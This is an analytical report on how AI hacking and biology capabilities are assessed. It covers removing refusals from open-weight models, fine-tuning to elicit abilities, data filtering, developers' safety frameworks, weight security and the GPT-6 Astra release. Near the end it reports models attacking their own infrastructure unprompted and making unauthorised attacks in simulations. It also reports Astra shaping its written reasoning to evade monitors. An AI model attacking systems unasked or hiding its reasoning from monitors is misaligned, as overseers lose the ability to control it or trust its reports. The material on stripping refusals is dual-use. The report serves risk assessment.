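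Epoch AI could not tell how much the model had contributed to finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would still matter a great deal, because few people are available to check the reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by late May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed.

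In August Semgrep went further than AISLE and concluded that the scaffold matters more than the model. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how many of 144 confirmed flaws each model found, all of a single type common in web applications. Mythos, running in Anthropic's own security product, found 20 of them (13.9%) and came 15th of 17. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 found 16% for $4.29 a run. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst.

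The ranking is weak evidence about Mythos as a model, because Semgrep could run it only inside a product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and graded its answers by a different method from the others. The 6.5-fold figure also does not show that scaffolds matter much more than models, since the weakest and strongest models without special scaffolds differed 5.7-fold (6.7% against 38.2%). One of the three scaffolds was Semgrep's own product. Still, the 6.5-fold spread for one model is much larger than the differences between competent scaffolds in most coding comparisons. When the task is to search a large codebase for one known type of flaw, a scaffold can do much of the searching by choosing what the model reads.

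Together, the experiments support the claim that a good system can stand in for a strong model when finding simpler kinds of flaw, which a cheap model can recognise when a program shows it every piece of code. The public tests give almost no support for the same claim about exploits against well-defended software. A rule that covers only the strongest models would therefore miss much of the risk from flaw-finding, but would still cover the development of these exploits, which weaker models could rarely complete in these tests. To check whether this remains true, an assessor has to test last year's models with this year's scaffolds, including one that experts have built for exploits.

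Anthropic has widened access by changing the system around the model. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards send cybersecurity questions to the older Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that a limited group received the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5, and that Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 partners. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

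The price has also fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. Part of the argument for weaker models was that Mythos cost much more to run. For approved users, the gap between its price and its rivals' April prices has narrowed considerably.

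## What fine-tuning unlocks or adds once the weights are available

Anthropic could widen access to its strongest models in stages because it kept their weights on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release day. Other people can then fine-tune their own copies to remove the model's refusals, bring out an ability it has but rarely shows, or teach it something it could not do before.

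Suppose a model refuses a fraction r of some kind of request, and succeeds at a fraction p of those it attempts. Its measured success rate is then

(1 − r) × p.

Removing refusals lowers the refusal rate, r, to zero but does not change p, the model's success rate when it attempts a task. Bringing out an existing ability raises p from a low value, and teaching a new one raises p from zero.

Only removing refusals and bringing out an ability fit the idea of a latent hazard, because p was already above zero in the weights the assessor examined. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, part of the danger comes from what the attacker supplies, such as data, expert labour or a stronger model to learn from. An assessor can allow for this by assuming a specific attacker with a set training budget, but the result then depends on the attacker's resources as well as the model. The compute-equivalent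 gains from 2023 don't separate these cases, since uncovering an ability and creating one can raise a score by the same amount.

### Removing refusals

A benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, measures how consistently a model refuses requests a terrorist might make, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports the results from October 2026. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta introduced in 2024, scored 97 out of 100, while a copy with its refusals stripped out scored about 3. All 13 stripped models tested failed. In an earlier pilot, which The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) covered in July, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests.

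According to CBS News, versions of popular open-weight models with their safeguards removed appear online less than three days after the originals, often as free downloads. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

Refusals are not very reliable even in unmodified models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that of 134 models, 81 gave a complete answer to at least some of the 627 requests and another 51 gave useful advice. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot check who is asking.

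The fall from 97 to 3 is a change in r. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may well give poor advice. Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism, makes this distinction in Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. A model's capability limits how much help it can give, and its guardrails determine how much of that help users get.

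Removing refusals also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated", the usual term for models with their refusals removed, should not be equated with "harmful". When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the work as an attack, so its staff used Chinese open-weight models instead.

Fine-tuning may have few refusals to remove on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times.

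### How many attempts reveal an ability

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether further training with reinforcement learning can also raise p, and from what starting point. Developers make reasoning models by having a model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming exercises. A program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This raises scores a great deal. The disagreement is over whether the model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable at ones it could already solve.

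To find out, researchers compare the model before and after this training and give both many attempts at each problem. They call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. For one problem with a success probability of p per attempt, the expected value is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose, with invented success rates, that a base model (the original model before further training) has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two, so its average score on a single attempt rises from 2% to 48%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves 99.4% on average and the trained model only 80%. The base model could therefore already solve all ten problems, and training made it more reliable on eight while removing its ability to solve the other two. An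 assessment based only on first attempts would wrongly conclude that training had created the ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them once k, the number of attempts per problem, reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. For two contest problems, the researchers found that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions.

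### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One objection is that allowing many attempts also rewards lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before it, for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

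Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses, and read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems. Their samples were small, and Wen and colleagues relied on another AI model as the judge, with some manual checks. But guessing can't explain the programming results, because a wrong program almost never passes all its tests by luck.

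*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that pass@256 usually falls but argues that this doesn't mean the model learned nothing. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If a model succeeds in one of the eight, its estimated chance of success within 256 attempts is already almost 1, so more practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256. The extra practice can still make the model's solutions less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems that it had never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

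This is good evidence that the set of solvable problems can grow in practice, but weaker evidence of a wholly new ability. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may have been solvable before, but only very rarely.

The base model's earlier training may explain much of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Mathematics and programming are well covered, so reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability there. *Select and Improve* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning helped a model chain together longer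 series of steps if it had already seen short chains, but did nothing if it had seen only the separate steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that practice on simple sub-tasks can produce complex reasoning that the base model lacked.

A recent study of a model's internal states favours the reliability account, though only in a very easy setting. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the training hardly changed how clearly its internal states registered mistakes that the researchers had planted in its working.

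If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common, testers can estimate its effect without training the model, by giving it hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting every problem it solves at least once. Yue and colleagues compared six training methods and found that the trained models' first-attempt scores stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. In fields that the original training covered well, this test would therefore err on the side of caution by overstating what current training achieves. It could miss an ability in a field that the original training barely touched, so testers should also fine-tune the model there.

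An attacker may not care whether an ability is new. Someone who gets only one attempt at breaking into a live network before the defenders notice benefits greatly if the chance of success rises from 2% to 60%.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Reinforcement learning is expensive, but fine-tuning on a small set of worked examples can have a similar effect. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 problems with long written solutions from a collection of 59,000 and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that the training took 26 minutes on sixteen graphics processors, which costs a few tens of dollars. The fine-tuned model became more accurate the longer it reasoned. *s1* made it continue by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait".

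*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites s1 and LIMO, another 2025 project with a small training set, as evidence that simple fine-tuning can elicit long reasoning. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics that is new to a 32-billion-parameter model, so they probably taught it a way of working through problems. The survey also reports that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit from long solutions and do better with short ones. We would expect this if the training draws on ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

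The line between eliciting an ability and teaching one is less clear when a stronger model writes the training examples, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation does add ability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given, which models trained with reinforcement learning had not done.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

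Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much a capable attacker could teach an open-weight model about weapons or hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, a strong reinforcement-learning set-up, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million.

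The team first made a version that refused almost nothing, while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained for two fields:

- In biology, the model practised with a web browser on public and private sets of specialist questions. Its hardest task was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team made extra practice material by having another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real ones.
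- In hacking, it practised on 264 challenges from security competitions, with a command line and a browser. The team blocked websites that contained the answers and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI left out the third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to the threshold.

The team used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to measure what attackers could already download, and OpenAI's own o3 to measure what they might get out of a closed model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals.

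| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
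| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not tested |

On the test with long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. A tester who used only the released model would have recorded no capability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, so much of it came from unlocking existing ability rather than teaching new skills. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts on protocol errors, the skill the researchers had tried hardest to teach.

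Hacking was a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities, since gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks and the browser rarely helped. Specialist training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither distillation from a precursor of o3 nor a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next steps added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, which the original training had already tried to correct. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

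OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their training data were small and incomplete, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Some results were uncertain by several points, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. They also note that small marginal risks can add up as the baseline moves.

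Another limitation is that OpenAI was assessing its own product. Still, the design is close to what the attacker-based view requires. The result comes from one model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and a model with less prior training might have gained more.

Developers releasing weights today can reuse OpenAI's method for assessing marginal risk, but they can't rely on its conclusion, which quickly became outdated. In the summer of 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. By July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", before stalling. OpenAI and AISI used different networks, so their results are only roughly comparable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can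 lack oversight*, Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by filtering the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program first looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main training documents. A milder version sent some of them to a small AI classifier for a further check. The filtering took less than 1% of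 the computation used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of threat-related biology that did not let them compare the possible answers. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose safeguards were added after training, since those safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text undid the added safeguards, but it left the filtered models unchanged.

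That attack was fairly cheap, however. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to $200 at the prices for s1. Its 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the 550 billion in the original training. An attacker who could do 1% as much training as the original could use about 18 times as much text, and the attacker in OpenAI's study could spend thousands of times as much money. The experiment shows that filtering raises the cost of restoring the knowledge, but not by how much.

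Tools expose a more serious weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then performed well, much like the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply such passages, so filtering reduces the hazard much more for a model alone than for one in a scaffold. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made the model worse at using the summaries. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

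Filtering can still be useful. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. The test was also easier than real research, because each summary contained the answer. An attacker would have to find the right papers and combine them, and some laboratory knowledge isn't written down.

A partial filter seems to achieve much less. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After removing refusals from both models, they found about the same performance in biology. They suggest that an attacker may gain little by putting the missing text back. Alternatively, half the text may have been enough to learn from.

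According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism now recommends that developers filter out hazardous knowledge and known terrorist content. Filtering is most promising for subjects that depend on specialised facts. It would be much harder for hacking if the ability comes from general skill in code and reasoning, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview, because any useful model needs that skill.

### How far open-weight models lag

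With closed models, defenders have until an open-weight model catches up before attackers can download similar abilities without safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It dated each open-weight model against the closed model that performed about as well:

- On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, five months its senior.
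- On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new.

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably understated their ability slightly. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gives a narrower range near the top of AISI's. Because the two ranges overlap, they aren't evidence that the gap has widened since July.

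As open-weight models catch up, the ability also becomes cheaper. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Copies with the refusals removed appear within about three days of an open-weight model's release, so this step adds almost nothing to the several months by which open-weight models lag closed ones. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would not have to wait those months.

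## How developers' safety frameworks treat model weights

A developer that keeps its weights secret decides how well to guard them largely under rules it wrote itself. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous abilities a company tests its strongest models for, what level of ability is too high, and what the company will do when a model reaches it. The research group SaferAI found twelve companies with such a framework when it assessed them in December 2025, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

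Anthropic's framework, first published in September 2023, scored highest of the twelve. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI also published its first framework in 2023, and version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) released a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

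### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, with two thresholds for each: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

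Several of these thresholds cover what a model could do with added tools or equipment. A model is Critical in biology if someone could connect it to tools and equipment and have it engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. One of the two definitions of Critical hacking ability refers to a "tool-augmented model". These definitions follow the capability view, so OpenAI can't clear a model just because its own product lacks the equipment.

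Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, under the heading "capability or usage":

- AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- AI that lets a well-funded team develop a new weapon of this kind without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.
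- AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is capable enough of independent action and deception to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later.
- AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that dramatically accelerates AI progress.

The two weapons thresholds describe attackers, while the sabotage threshold mostly describes how a model is deployed. The same weights could therefore be below the sabotage threshold in a public chatbot and above it once Anthropic uses them to help train their successors.

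The threshold for accelerated progress depends on events outside the model. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use 3 times as much computation each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9²). In July Anthropic clarified that if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the threshold isn't crossed, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Whether a given model crosses it could therefore depend on whether other causes are slowing research that year. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to put into practice.

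None of the four thresholds covers hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April. The gap in OpenAI's framework is political persuasion. The Frontier Governance Framework does include harmful manipulation, but there OpenAI takes the system view and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

For some of these abilities, both companies use a fixed baseline to avoid the problem of a moving one. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

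### Elicitation and later enhancements

OpenAI's testing rules are close to those that would follow from the attacker-based view. Under these rules, tests should approximate everything that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get the model to do. OpenAI therefore promises to test with the highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound and says it will reassess its tests as techniques change.

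In its 2023 policy, Anthropic required testers to use 1% as much computation for elicitation as had been used for training, and to leave a sixfold buffer below each threshold. If that buffer is measured in training computation, it would have covered one enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training computation, but not one of the stronger ones equivalent to a twentyfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

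After the first year, Anthropic also found lapses in how it had followed its own rules (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

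Version 3.4 has neither the buffer nor a set method of elicitation. Anthropic now publishes a "Risk Report" every three to six months, in which it must argue that the benefits of its models justify their risks. The change makes sense if testing methods go out of date as quickly as Anthropic believes. But outsiders can't check whether an argument is strong enough in the way they could have checked whether Anthropic had spent 1% on elicitation.

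The table compares the three documents.

| | Anthropic, policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What thresholds describe | Help to particular attackers, AI with access to sensitive assets, and the pace of research | Mostly what a model could do, in places with tools added | Similar tiers for models, but manipulation is left mainly to the product |
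| Required elicitation | No fixed method | Best scaffolds and settings, almost no refusals, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | "State-of-the-art" tests, with no fixed method |
| Allowance for later enhancements | Regular reports, with no numerical buffer | Results are a lower bound, and OpenAI watches for new techniques | Results are a lower bound, with safety margins of no stated size |
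| Trigger for stronger protection of weights | Recommendations for the whole industry at three of the four thresholds | High in any category; at Critical, development stops until a stricter standard exists | None; it covers all unreleased weights |
| When to assess again | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable models | When a new or changed deployment might reach a threshold | A six-monthly check on whether to update reports, and lighter tests when a model's risk may have changed |

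In practice, OpenAI's safety margin is to treat a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule out that it is. This is a cautious way to handle uncertainty in current tests, but it doesn't specify how much room to leave for scaffolds developed later.

OpenAI's rules may also let it skip retesting when a model has become more dangerous. Every six months the company decides whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it needn't do so if their capabilities have not materially changed. It isn't clear whether a much better scaffold published by an outsider would count as a change, since it would make the model more dangerous without altering the weights. The Preparedness Framework also ordinarily requires no further safeguards for a model that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below High, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This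 is risky when the parent model is just below High, because distillation can add ability.

### Why theft needs its own defences

Both companies separate safeguards on use from security against theft. In its plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards on use: access rules suited to each group of users, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the answers, and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks. To guard against theft, it planned to require approval from several people for access to the weights, make that access temporary, give researchers tools that work without it, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

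All four layers of safeguards on use depend on Anthropic running the model, so they don't limit what someone can do with a stolen copy. The security rules treat the weights themselves as dangerous, much as a laboratory locks up a pathogen whether or not anyone plans to experiment with it.

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to the public, but it requires security controls while the model is still in development. For AI that improves itself, security controls are the only safeguard required at High. OpenAI explains that it will need very strong security by the time a model reaches Critical and wants to have made progress by then.

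Publishing the weights gives up both kinds of protection. OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in 2025, treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Its rules also require it to strictly limit access to a High model's weights, so it would be hard to publish such a model under them. Zhang noted that some developers of open-weight models have published hardly any rules of this kind.

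In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it then applied, so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request, seemed more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights.

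This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights, but weaker if the thief publishes them, because a company can fix a jailbreak but can't recall published weights. As an illustration, suppose a jailbreak gives 10,000 people an unguarded model for three days, and a leak gives 1,000 people the same model for two years. The jailbreak provides 30,000 person-days of access and the leak 730,000. If harm rises in proportion to access, the leak is the smaller risk only if it is at least 24 times less likely.

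### RAND's security levels

To decide how much security is enough, a developer has to say whom it wants to keep out. RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for this in 2024 in a report on securing model weights. It has five security levels, each named for the kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take an opportunity but don't make a great effort.
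- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The scale applies the attacker-based approach to the developer's own defences. It also indicates who could steal a model, whereas the tests behind a capability threshold can show whether the model would be dangerous if stolen.

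Anthropic thinks AI that helps create new biological or chemical weapons, or that automates research, would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 on this scale. For AI that helps create known weapons of these kinds, it asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic would set the level of security according to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety agreement. If the main rivals joined such an agreement, they would no longer need to treat one another as threats, so the same weights would need less protection.

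However, SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching it alone. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections and to run ambitious security research projects. ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, so it is hard to place fully at RAND's third level, which covers insiders as well as criminals.

OpenAI describes its security by its practices instead. For models with High capability, it lists encryption, strict access limits, isolated workloads, round-the-clock incident response staff and outside audits, and it refers to general information security standards such as ISO 27001. A good auditor can check whether these practices exist, but a reader can't tell from them whether a state could still steal the weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, makes a similar criticism of the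 framework's sections on safeguards, which generally give no level of assurance.

### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used to measure the effect of its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses separately what the model can do without refusals and how well each safeguard works. It made both assessments of GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September 2026 and was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical for hacking.

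Much of the evidence came from benchmarks. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

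Experts at OpenAI then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. It ran in the ordinary Codex scaffold, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents, and the experts could supervise it but not give it ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, again within 12 hours.

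Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra, got more limited results. On its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. One definition of Critical requires exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The laboratory work OpenAI describes covers one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI interpreted its own threshold cautiously.

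In biology, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as a success. Leaving those questions out would give about 86% (63/(100 − 27)), which is also above the warning level. OpenAI classed Astra as High in biology.

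Astra scored well below the warning levels on most of the tests for Critical biology, and removing its refusals made little difference. On a test about how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, for example, the released model scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, while the warning level was 0.75.

The findings so far are about the model, although OpenAI needed a scaffold and tools to obtain the most important ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". It then argues that Astra is safe to release because of the system around it.

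That argument has to cover misuse by customers and harmful actions that nobody asked for. Against misuse, OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and initially limiting access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, so OpenAI needs the other safeguards to catch what gets through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

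OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure without being asked when a task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. However, the AI Security Institute found, also in September, that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is a reason not to rely on Astra's result in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning and stops suspicious activity, but it found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol did and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

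Nearly all of this protection is lost if someone steals the weights, so the argument for release assumes that nobody will. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and tightened access to them, but in its account of these measures it does not say which attackers they would stop. There is much less published evidence for the security of the weights than for the claim about the model, which is supported by scores, error estimates and an outside test.

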